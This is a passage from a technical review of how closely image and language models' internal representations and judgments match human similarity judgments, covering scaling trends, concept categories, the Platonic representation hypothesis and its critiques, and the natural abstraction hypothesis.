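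The ResNet-50 version of CLIP often scored highest even when another model had produced the answers. When EfficientNet B7 had produced them, other models often predicted the answers better than it did. Comparing probed scores may therefore favour CLIP over some highly accurate ImageNet classifiers, which would affect the measured relationship between accuracy and alignment. However, this bias can't be the only reason for EfficientNet B7's low score, because its similarities are also far from human ones before any fitting.

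The learning tasks used by Demircan and colleagues probably suffer less from this problem, because their linear model learns from the correct answers and the human data determine only a few coefficients at the end. Avitan and Golan recommend restricting the map or choosing pictures on which the models disagree. Many random triplets, such as two animals and a hammer, do little to tell models apart because nearly every model answers them alike.

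Without fitting (zero-shot), models are easier to identify from their answers, but they predict human choices much less well. Neither score alone is the right measure. If larger models improve on zero-shot scores but not on probed scores, size has probably changed how much weight models give to features that smaller models already had. A rise in both scores would be better evidence that larger models represent something new.

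### Context pictures and the choice of layer

Letting similarity depend on context can also change which model looks most human. Born and colleagues first apply one fixed linear map to every picture and then compute the similarity of pictures i and j, given a context picture c, as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the mapped vectors, scaled to length 1. A small network computes the matrix A(c) from the context picture. If A(c) changes nothing, the result is the ordinary cosine. If the context is a deer, A(c) can give more weight to the directions that distinguish animals.

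| Model | Unaltered vectors | Fixed map | Fixed map and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Supervised transformer after AligNet training | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

DINOv2 leads SigLIP by more than six points with unaltered vectors and by less than one point with a fixed map. SigLIP leads once the context picture is taken into account. The supervised transformer is always last of the three original models, but nearly catches up with the others after AligNet training.

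Context helps partly because of how the researchers constructed the triplets. In the original experiment, people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like the one in the middle. Born and colleagues combined these two with each of the six rejected pictures, counted the rejected picture as the odd one out, and used the middle picture as the context. The participants had compared everything with that picture, so a model that isn't given it lacks information people used. All the models were base versions with vectors of 768 numbers, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

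The choice of layer is especially a problem when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models usually have more layers. Researchers who always use the final layer may miss human-like similarities in a deep model's earlier layers. But if they report each model's best layer, a model with 48 layers has more chances to score high by luck than one with 12, unless they choose the layer using separate data. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used only the encoder's output, so their downward trend doesn't show whether the earlier layers of large transformers still match human judgments of distortion.

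According to Shah and colleagues, other technical choices can also substantially change a model's similarities, such as whether the vector for a category comes from its name or from an average over examples. Such choices affect comparisons with reading times too. Researchers use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it after the preceding words, to predict how long people take to read it. Larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better, and surprisal from a middle layer sometimes predicts them better than surprisal from the final layer.

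### Ratings and the relations between them

The same answers can give different results depending on how researchers score them. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, 211 students and several language models rated 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. Half the sentences were ordinary examples of their type, such as "Just bite the bullet", and the other half were altered versions that lacked the feature in question.

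The researchers scored the ratings in two ways. For direct agreement, they averaged each of the 40 ratings over all sentences of one type and correlated the model's averages with the human averages. For relational agreement, they calculated the distance between every pair of sentences across the 40 ratings, then used RSA to compare the human and model distances. Both scores come from written answers, so neither measures the vectors inside the models.

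The second prompt in the table differs from the first only by adding instructions to keep the rating between 1 and 10 and to justify it in one sentence.

| Model | Direct, first prompt | Direct, second prompt | Relational, first prompt | Relational, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
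| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

With the first prompt, Gemma and Mistral have the same direct agreement, but Gemma's relational agreement is much higher. The small change in prompt cut Llama's relational agreement by more than half but left its direct agreement almost unchanged. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the randomness in a model's answers, which may be why direct agreement is usually higher and more stable. Randomness in the human ratings is a less likely cause of the low relational scores, because two halves of the human group agreed closely on the relations between ordinary sentences.

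The study also compared Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, relational agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm and from 0.43 to 0.69 for slang. For emotional sentences, it fell across the three models from 0.70 to 0.31. The researchers found no consistent benefit of size. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the models come from three generations and the two largest are close in size.

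Linhardt and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed better with people in their answers, but not in their internal vectors. Researchers studying a commercial model can usually see only its answers, so they would have reported a strong effect of size.

### The size trend for each judgment and measure

The table combines these results with those from the 78 image models of Muttenthaler and colleagues, the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained, and the 77 language models of Studdiford and colleagues. Larger models mostly match people better on tasks with a correct answer, such as naming an object or learning a rule. The match also mostly improves with size in language models' written answers, which depend partly on following instructions. Larger models tend to match people less well where people respond to visual detail that a classifier learns to ignore. The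 trend is mostly flat for judgments of which objects belong together, which have no correct answer. This pattern is only a rough guide, because few of the studies varied only size, and some report accuracy instead of size.

| Judgment | Measure | Models | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which distorted patch is closer to the original | Distances between vectors | ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers | Rises, then falls with accuracy |
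| Quality of a distorted picture | Rank correlation with distances between vectors | Vision transformers | Falls with size |
| Which parts of a picture are useful | Agreement with saliency maps | ImageNet networks | Falls with accuracy |
| Odd one out among three objects | Zero-shot accuracy | 78 image models | No clear trend |
| Odd one out among three objects | Accuracy with a linear probe | 78 image models | No clear trend overall; slight rise among CLIP ResNets |
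| Choices while learning a category or reward | R² based on the probability of people's choices | Image and image-text models | Rises with size |
| Naming the object in a picture | Correlation between patterns of confusion | More than 600 image networks trained for the study | Rises slowly with compute |
| Which of two objects is more like a third | Procrustes R² from prompted answers | 77 language models | Rises with size, but not after adjustment for other properties |
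| Which of two words is closer in meaning to a third | Cosine between vectors | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models | Flat |
| Which of two words is closer in meaning to a third | Prompted answers | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models | Rises with size |
| Ratings of figurative sentences | RSA on the ratings | Three Gemma models | No consistent trend |

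## Which kinds of concept models share with people

The trends so far come from averages over many objects, and two models can have the same average while sharing quite different concepts with people. Suppose a test has equal numbers of triplets about animals and sport. A model that agrees with people on 90% of the animal triplets and 30% of the sport triplets scores 60% overall, the same as a model that agrees on 60% of each. A large improvement on one kind of concept can also barely change the average. If 2% of the triplets depend on sports equipment, a model that goes from 40% to 80% agreement on them gains only 0.8 percentage points overall.

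Some concepts are claimed to be natural, meaning that a learner would form them from the world without human guidance. Animals share bodies, movement and ancestry whether or not anyone names them, while a crown, a throne and a sceptre belong together because of human institutions. If the claim is right, models should come to agree with people about animals more easily than about royal objects. Testing this requires measuring agreement on each kind of concept separately rather than averaging over both.

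### Concepts in image models

Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets from their 78-model study by concept, using the 45 dimensions that VICE finds in human judgments. For each triplet, they took the pair of objects a and b that people had left together and found the dimension j with the largest sum

xₐⱼ + x_bⱼ

where xₐⱼ is the value of object a on dimension j. If the pair is a cat and a dog, the sum will probably be largest on an animal dimension, and the triplet then counts as a test of that concept. They used only triplets that VICE predicts correctly.

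Food and animals were easy to recover from the models' representations, but sports and royal objects were much harder, especially for models trained on ImageNet. With a linear probe, the image-text models and ViT-G/14 did best on almost every concept, and their lead over the ImageNet models was largest for sports and royal objects. The ImageNet models matched people better on a few concepts, such as outdoor objects and powdery things.

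The ranking was less consistent without a probe. Image-text models were among the worst on vehicles, where ResNets trained with a cosine softmax did best. On one animal dimension, ImageNet models did clearly worst, even though ImageNet contains many images of dogs and birds. Training on many examples of a concept is evidently not enough to make a model give it the same weight people do.

The researchers also used linear regression to predict each object's position on each human dimension. For most models, R² was above 0.7 on the leading dimensions, which explain the most human choices, and generally fell for less important dimensions. Without a probe, the best ImageNet model beat ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids, but the regression predicted every dimension better from ViT-G/14's representations. The larger model therefore represented those four concepts but gave them less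 weight.

Some of the decline may come from the data, because the regression has few examples to learn from when few objects have high values on a dimension. But the royal dimension ranks seventh of the 45, above vehicles, so low importance can't be the whole reason for its poor fit. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so a model has to learn the connection from something other than appearance. It could learn it from captions, which would fit the idea that royal objects are a less natural group than animals. However, ViT-G/14 did well without captions.

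### Concepts in language models

Studdiford and colleagues divided the 128 objects in their comparison of 77 language models into categories and computed Procrustes R² within each one. Alignment was higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. They describe this as a difference between inanimate and animate things, though food fits awkwardly into the second group. The order of the categories was fairly consistent across models, with a Kendall's τ of 0.45. (If two models rank categories with a τ of 0.45, they agree on the order of nearly three quarters of the pairs.)

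They then measured the distance between each object's position in a model's map and its position in the human map, and tested whether nine properties of the object predicted this distance. Objects that people rate as more concrete, or more typical of their category, tended to be closer to their human positions. Words with several meanings tended to be further away.

The last result may have little to do with concepts. The list includes *mouse* and *fly*, and people saw photographs of the animals, while the models received only the words. A model's answers about *mouse* may therefore partly reflect the computer device rather than the animal. The effect of concreteness also comes from a narrow range, because all 128 objects can be photographed.

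### Why the results for animals and food differ

Image models seem to share people's concepts of animals and food particularly well, while language models seem to share them particularly badly, but the two studies tested different things. In the image study, a triplet about animals usually contains two animals and something else, so a model can succeed by separating animals from everything else. The language study compared how the animals are arranged relative to one another. A model that placed all 20 animals on the list far from the furniture, but put the badger closer to the puffin than to the chipmunk, would do well in the image study and badly in the language study.

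Studdiford and colleagues observed that instruction tuning drew members of the same category together and moved different categories apart. This helps a model tell animals from furniture, but it doesn't necessarily improve how the model arranges animals relative to one another.

The human map is also less certain within categories. If a tenth of all objects were animals, only about one random triplet in 1,000 would contain three of them, so the distance between a badger and a chipmunk must be inferred mostly from comparisons with other things. This doesn't explain why furniture and containers scored higher, because they have the same problem. Category size might explain it, because a rotation in 30 dimensions can fit a few points more easily than many.

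There could still be a real difference between the categories. One piece of furniture or container differs from another largely in what people use it for, and people write about that. Animals and foods differ more in colour, shape and texture, which the human participants could see in the photographs. Language models also matched human ratings of words less well on sensory properties than on non-sensory ones. To test this explanation, researchers would need to score both kinds of model on the same objects, between and within categories.

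### The same choice for different reasons

A model can agree with people about which objects belong together and still group them by different properties. For example, if asked to pick the odd one out of a banana, a lemon and a hammer, a person and a model might both pick the hammer, the person because the other two are food and the model because they are yellow. Given a banana, a canary and a red apple, the person would pick the canary and the model would pick the apple.

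*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* describes a way to detect such differences. The researchers treated VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, as a participant and computed its choices on 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then applied VICE to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

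Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 and four other networks had many more visual and mixed ones. CLIP, which was trained on captions, still had this visual bias, but less of it. As a check, the researchers also predicted each dimension from word vectors learned from text alone, which should work better for semantic dimensions, and found a similar bias.

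The human and VGG-16 similarity tables had a correlation of 0.55. The network's best-matched dimension had a correlation of 0.80 with its closest human counterpart, while others had much lower correlations. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement between the tables, so the agreement didn't come from just a few good matches.

Even dimensions that looked alike differed in detail. The network's animal dimension had low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Perhaps the network had learned partly from the surroundings in which animals appear. The researchers had examined its dimensions with three common methods: highlighting the relevant parts of a picture, generating pictures that produce a high value, and editing a picture's colour, shape or background. These methods had largely confirmed the labels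 people gave the dimensions. The differences became clear only when the researchers compared the dimensions directly with human ones.

To find out which dimensions drive individual choices, the researchers removed them one at a time and calculated

relevance of dimension j = p − p₋ⱼ

where p is the probability of the choice with all dimensions included and p₋ⱼ is its probability without dimension j. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for human choices, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for VGG-16. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions. An odd-one-out score counts these as full agreement, so it can overstate how far a model shares the concept behind a choice.

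VGG-16 dates from 2014, and five networks are too few to show whether the visual bias shrinks with scale. CLIP's smaller bias is encouraging, but either its captions or its larger, more varied training set could explain it.

### Category boundaries, broad relations and fine differences

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* proposes that models represent relations between similar things, such as breeds of dog, better than broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish, and so fail to capture the full hierarchy of human concepts. In an ImageNet transformer, for example, lizards were represented close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, lizards moved closer to other animals.

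The researchers collected the new odd-one-out judgments to test this diagnosis. Broad triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the share of triplets on which each model, without AligNet training, agreed with the majority of people. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

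| | Boundary | Broad | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ImageNet transformer | 92.2% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Large ImageNet transformer | 93.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| SigLIP, base version | 82.0% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| DINOv2 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.2% | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| One person | 89.2% | 61.9% | 65.9% |

The larger of the two ImageNet transformers is better at category boundaries but worse at both other levels, so an average could mislead, because whether size appears to help depends on the mix of triplets. The more capable Gemini model scored 6.3 points higher than the other on broad triplets, 2.5 points higher on fine ones and less than one point higher on boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on broad triplets almost as often as a single person did. This is some evidence that greater capability can increase agreement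 with people on broad relations, though the two commercial models may differ in many ways besides capability.

The results support only part of the diagnosis. Models are good at category boundaries, but most are poor at both broad relations and fine differences. The fine triplets are also an imperfect test of relations between breeds, because all three pictures can show the same breed, and people then have to judge by things such as pose or colour.

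On the older similarity ratings from Peterson et al., the large ImageNet transformer correlated with people at 0.12 across broad categories and 0.22 within single ones, as the diagnosis predicts. SigLIP showed the reverse, with 0.39 across categories and 0.33 within them, and DINOv2's two correlations were nearly equal. A particular weakness on broad relations therefore seems most typical of ImageNet classifiers. Training on labels could explain this, because it directly rewards only correct category boundaries.

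Broad relations were also the hardest for people. The median response time was 3.25 seconds for broad triplets, 3.07 for fine ones and 2.04 for boundary ones. People may have to weigh several possible relations when no two pictures share a category, and they disagree more about the answer. Some of the models' low agreement with people on broad triplets therefore reflects disagreement among people. But AligNet training raised agreement to between 65% and 69% for all the image models, so a much closer match was possible.

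### More abstract relations

Some human concepts are about a relation, such as sameness, rather than a kind of thing. Two circles and two squares have different shapes, but both are pairs of identical things. Match-to-sample tasks can test such concepts by showing a picture and asking which of several others goes with it.

Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, used three such tasks, one on visual and semantic similarity, one on the regularity of shapes, and one on relations. They compared more than 200 published networks with macaques, adults and children in the United States, and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. Including several human groups matters for claims about natural concepts, because agreement with American adults alone could reflect their schooling or culture.

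As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both networks and monkeys diverged further from those of human adults. Li and colleagues suggest that such networks may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution, but monkeys and networks could fail to choose as adults do for different reasons. RSA also showed that the networks' representations shared some structure with those of all the human groups. A network may therefore represent some of the relevant similarities without using them to choose as an adult would.

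Agreement with people on relational tasks depended on a network's scale, language supervision, architecture and training method. In the odd-one-out study of 78 image models, by contrast, architecture and size made little difference. Scale may affect agreement on relational tasks but not on judgments about objects. However, many of the largest published image models learned from captions, so the effects of scale and language supervision are hard to separate.

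## Convergence among models and convergence on people

The evidence discussed so far compares models with people. Other researchers compare models with one another, and some report that more capable models represent things increasingly alike. Whether models are becoming more like one another is a separate question from whether they are becoming more like people, and from whether both models and people are approaching the structure of the world.

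Suppose two models and a group of people judge four photographs: a cat on grass, a dog on snow, a tractor on grass and a sledge on snow.

| Pair | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tractor and sledge | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cat and tractor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dog and sledge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Dog and tractor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and sledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

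The two models put the six pairs in the same order, so their RSA score with each other is 1, but each model's score with people is −0.03. Similarity depends on the background for the models and on the object for people. This doesn't make the models wrong about the world, since grass and snow are as real as cats and sledges.

If two models both match people almost perfectly, they must also nearly match each other. But agreement between models doesn't mean they match people, since the models may agree because they learned from similar photographs or because their developers used similar methods.

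### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data with different objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and better models capture more of the world that produces them.

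Their main measure compares lists of nearest neighbours:

m(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of k items closest to item i in model A, and the sum runs over all n items. In the invented table with k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the tractor in both models, and the other three items also have the same nearest neighbours in both, so m is 1. For people, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, and m between either model and people is 0.

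Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by giving the image model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions, with k set to 10. Language models that predicted text better also matched image models better, in a roughly linear relationship. CLIP matched language models best, as one would expect of a model trained on captions, but fine-tuning it to classify ImageNet pictures reduced the match.

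They also compared 78 image models (a different set from the 78 Muttenthaler and colleagues tested). Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more.

The highest score between a language model and an image model was 0.16, so on average they shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

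None of these tests involved people. The paper relies on earlier studies for similarities with the brain, but it reproduces a finding that models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them. It also finds a similar arrangement based on which colours occur together in pictures. Huh and colleagues also warn that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

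### Three proposed causes and a possible end point

The paper gives three reasons for convergence. First, each additional task rules out some representations. For example, the orthogonal and clustered codes for cats, dogs, cars and lorries both work for naming, but only the clustered code also works for judging which kinds are alike. Second, two large networks may both have the capacity to come close to the best representation, while two small ones may settle on different approximations to it. Third, a large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with network size.

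They also suggest what the networks might be converging on. For two events a and b, pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If cats and sofas each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. An idealised contrastive model, trained to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, learns representations whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, the co-occurrence counts are the same for both, so an image model and a text model would learn the same similarities.

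Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues themselves doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech". Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026) add that co-occurrence may differ between training sets. They know of no evidence that vectors of a few thousand numbers could reproduce the PMI of billions of items, and they question whether the argument applies to language models at all.

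Even if the argument holds, it doesn't predict human similarity judgments. Cats and sofas have a high PMI, but most people would group a cat with a dog rather than a sofa.

### How size can inflate similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common.

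One cause is width, the length of the vectors a model uses to represent items. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score, compares two complete tables of similarities between items. It should be 0 for two sets of unrelated random vectors, but it adds up squared quantities, so accidental matches accumulate instead of cancelling out. The score expected by chance therefore grows roughly with d/n, the vector length divided by the number of items. This ratio reached 8 in the comparisons of image and language models.

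The other cause is depth, because picking the best layer gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. The effect is larger when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation baseline. They shuffle the captions so that the picture of a cat might go with the caption for a lorry, compute all the layer scores again and record the highest. Repeating this many times shows what scores the same two models produce when the pairing means nothing. If τ is the value that 95% of the shuffled scores stay below, the calibrated score is

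s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.24, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.46. The calibrated scores are 0.08 and 0.07, so the large pair's apparent advantage disappears.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a Procrustes measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that global convergence largely disappears, although both correlations remain positive. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of that measure is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

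The models therefore converged on which items are neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who emphasised relations between things. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models, but only for the larger video models.

This refines the original claim more than it overturns it. The original paper relied mainly on nearest neighbours and, as Bangachev and colleagues point out, reported only a very weak trend with CKA. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the team contacted Huh and colleagues before publishing, and Brbić described the response as "very constructive". That account is second-hand and leaves unclear which conclusions Huh and colleagues accept.

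The width problem also applies to Procrustes comparisons between models and people. Studdiford and colleagues represented each of their 77 language models by a map with 30 dimensions, so the problem shouldn't affect the size trend among those models.

### How detailed is the remaining agreement?

Among 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the overlap between the nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for an image model and captions about the same make of car for a language model.

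Overlap between models of the same type stayed stable, so the larger set alone doesn't explain the drop. Overlap between the image and language models also stayed stable when the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. In their view, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items.

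Image models already match people well on the boundaries between categories, but not on broader relations or finer differences. The convergence between image and language models is therefore clearest where agreement with people is high, and it gives little reason to expect better agreement on the other two.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that the captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between MMLU score and overlap with DINOv3 was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear information about the picture seems to matter more than length. Overlap also rose with scores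 on science questions, but not significantly with those on mathematical problems. Even with good captions, the best pairs of separately trained image and language models scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same type.

Making models larger also seems to be an inefficient way to achieve this kind of convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters and a different training objective matched image models better than language models up to 660 times its size did.

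### The amount of data and the number of tasks

Bangachev and colleagues tested which model properties predict how similar two models' representations are. They compared 30 representations from text, image and image-text models, which gives 435 pairs, and used ridge regression to predict each pair's similarity from properties such as size, depth, width, release year and amount of training data. For most properties, they entered the smaller and larger values in each pair separately. Similarity increased with the size of the smaller training set, for both text and images, and with the release year of the older model. It was also higher when both models had learned from text.

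Their explanation is that limited data makes representations noisy. Suppose the noise in each model is 1/D, where D is the amount of training text in billions of words. For models trained on 10 billion and 1,000 billion words, the total noise is 1/10 + 1/1,000 = 0.101. Ten times more text for the second model reduces the total only to 0.1001, but ten times more for the first reduces it to 0.011, so the model with less data limits how well the two match.

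In a separate test, models agreed more closely about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if more examples reduce noise. But newer models also tend to be trained on more data and with better methods, and a regression can't fully separate these effects. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models have.

An experiment can vary the tasks directly. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks received code numbers for the cities, without a map or coordinates, and learned to predict answers such as the distance between two cities or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. The seven tasks were all based on the same coordinates.

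Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Learning distances produced thread-like structures, learning angles produced a curved sheet, and learning compass directions produced separate clusters. Networks trained on several tasks had more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. This supports the idea that training on more tasks causes convergence, in a setting where the structure of the world is known.

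However, a linear probe could also recover the coordinates from most of the single-task networks. These networks had learned where the cities were but represented that information in different overall arrangements, much as image models can contain human concepts without weighting them as people do.

Shared structure can also be fragile. After training networks on all seven tasks, Park added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic. Further training on certain tasks stopped the networks from fitting these cities into their existing map.

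*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) likewise found that probe scores generally improved with the number of tasks. But adding tasks also changed how much training the networks got on each one, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.

People also learn about the world through many tasks, but theirs include eating, carrying and avoiding things. If tasks shape representations, training models on many other tasks could make their representations more similar to each other without making them equally similar to people's.

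### Are the shared dimensions also the human ones?

Chen and Bonner found that the most brain-like dimensions of image networks are those most networks share, which is the most direct link between convergence among models and similarity to people. They measured how widely a dimension is shared by testing how well other networks could predict its values across 872 photographs. To measure how brain-like it is, they predicted the same values from activity in the visual cortex of eight people who had seen the photographs.

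Most dimensions scored close to zero on both scores, and a small group scored high on both. The correlation between the two scores was 0.65 across networks with different architectures and 0.68 across networks trained on different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because dimensions that vary strongly between pictures are easier to predict from any source. After adjusting for that, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32.

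Untrained networks also share dimensions, because they all process the same pictures, but these dimensions matched the brain much less well than those shared by trained networks. They mostly reflected simple properties, such as where a picture is light or dark. The most widely shared dimensions in the late layers of trained networks grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Learning therefore seems to produce at least some dimensions that networks and people have in common.

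Chen and Bonner point out that a dimension counts as shared only relative to the networks in the comparison. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, the networks would all share a dimension for red pixel count, but it would still tell us little about the brain. Their networks mostly learned from similar collections of natural photographs, though a preliminary test with more varied collections gave similar results. The study doesn't test whether larger networks have more of the shared dimensions.

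Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this with human judgments as well as brain data. They reduced each of 162 image models' representations of 22,248 THINGS photographs to 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). On average, the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

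But a model's number of parameters (r = 0.08) and ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.04) were essentially unrelated to how widely its dimensions were shared with other models. Models that are more like other models are also more like people, but larger models are not reliably more like either. This appears to conflict with Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable image models are more alike. However, they measured capability on a wide range of tasks, which may favour general representations more than ImageNet accuracy does, and they compared nearest neighbours instead of dimensions.

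Mahner and colleagues also found that the dimensions specific to a model contribute about as much to its overall similarities as the shared ones. People labelling the dimensions could find no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared ones, compared with 4% of the most shared. This helps explain how image models can have many human-like dimensions in common and still choose a different odd one out. Training on human similarity judgments made the dimensions of eight out of nine models somewhat more widely shared and improved their predictions of human choices.

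## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its weaker versions

AI models share some of their dimensions with one another and with people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this is because those dimensions are compact summaries of the world that almost any learner would find useful. Unlike the Platonic representation hypothesis, this hypothesis is explicitly about human concepts as well as AI models.

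*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, combines three claims. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away in space or time fits in a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but the position of each hair has no effect the mouse could predict. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use, such as "cat" and "running". The third is that many kinds of learner will come to use approximately the same ones.

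Any of these claims could fail on its own. The world might have compact summaries that people don't use, or models might converge on summaries that people lack. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* equates the summaries exactly with typical human concepts, so a common concept that isn't such a summary would count against that version of the hypothesis. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claims only that most human concepts are such summaries.

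Wentworth tested the first claim on an artificial network of randomly connected variables. According to a summary in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the information connecting them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This supports the claim that compact summaries exist, but it doesn't show that people use them, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

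### Natural latents and the biased coin

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions for a latent variable Λ to be a natural summary of what two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, have in common:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

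Mediation means that once Λ is known, X₁ doesn't further help predict X₂. Redundancy means that either set of observations is enough to work out Λ. H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, and ε is a small number that is 0 in the ideal case.

Suppose a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The share of heads in each batch estimates the bias with a standard error of

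√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

so the two batches might give 0.69 and 0.71. Either batch reveals the bias quite precisely, which approximately satisfies redundancy. Anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, which satisfies mediation.

Other summaries meet only one condition. The exact sequence of heads and tails in the first batch mediates trivially, because someone who knows it has nothing more to learn from that batch. But it isn't redundant, because the second batch doesn't reveal it. Whether heads outnumbered tails is redundant, since with a bias of 0.7 both batches will almost always contain more heads. But it doesn't mediate, because a majority of heads is consistent with any bias between 0.5 and 1, so the first batch would still help to predict the second.

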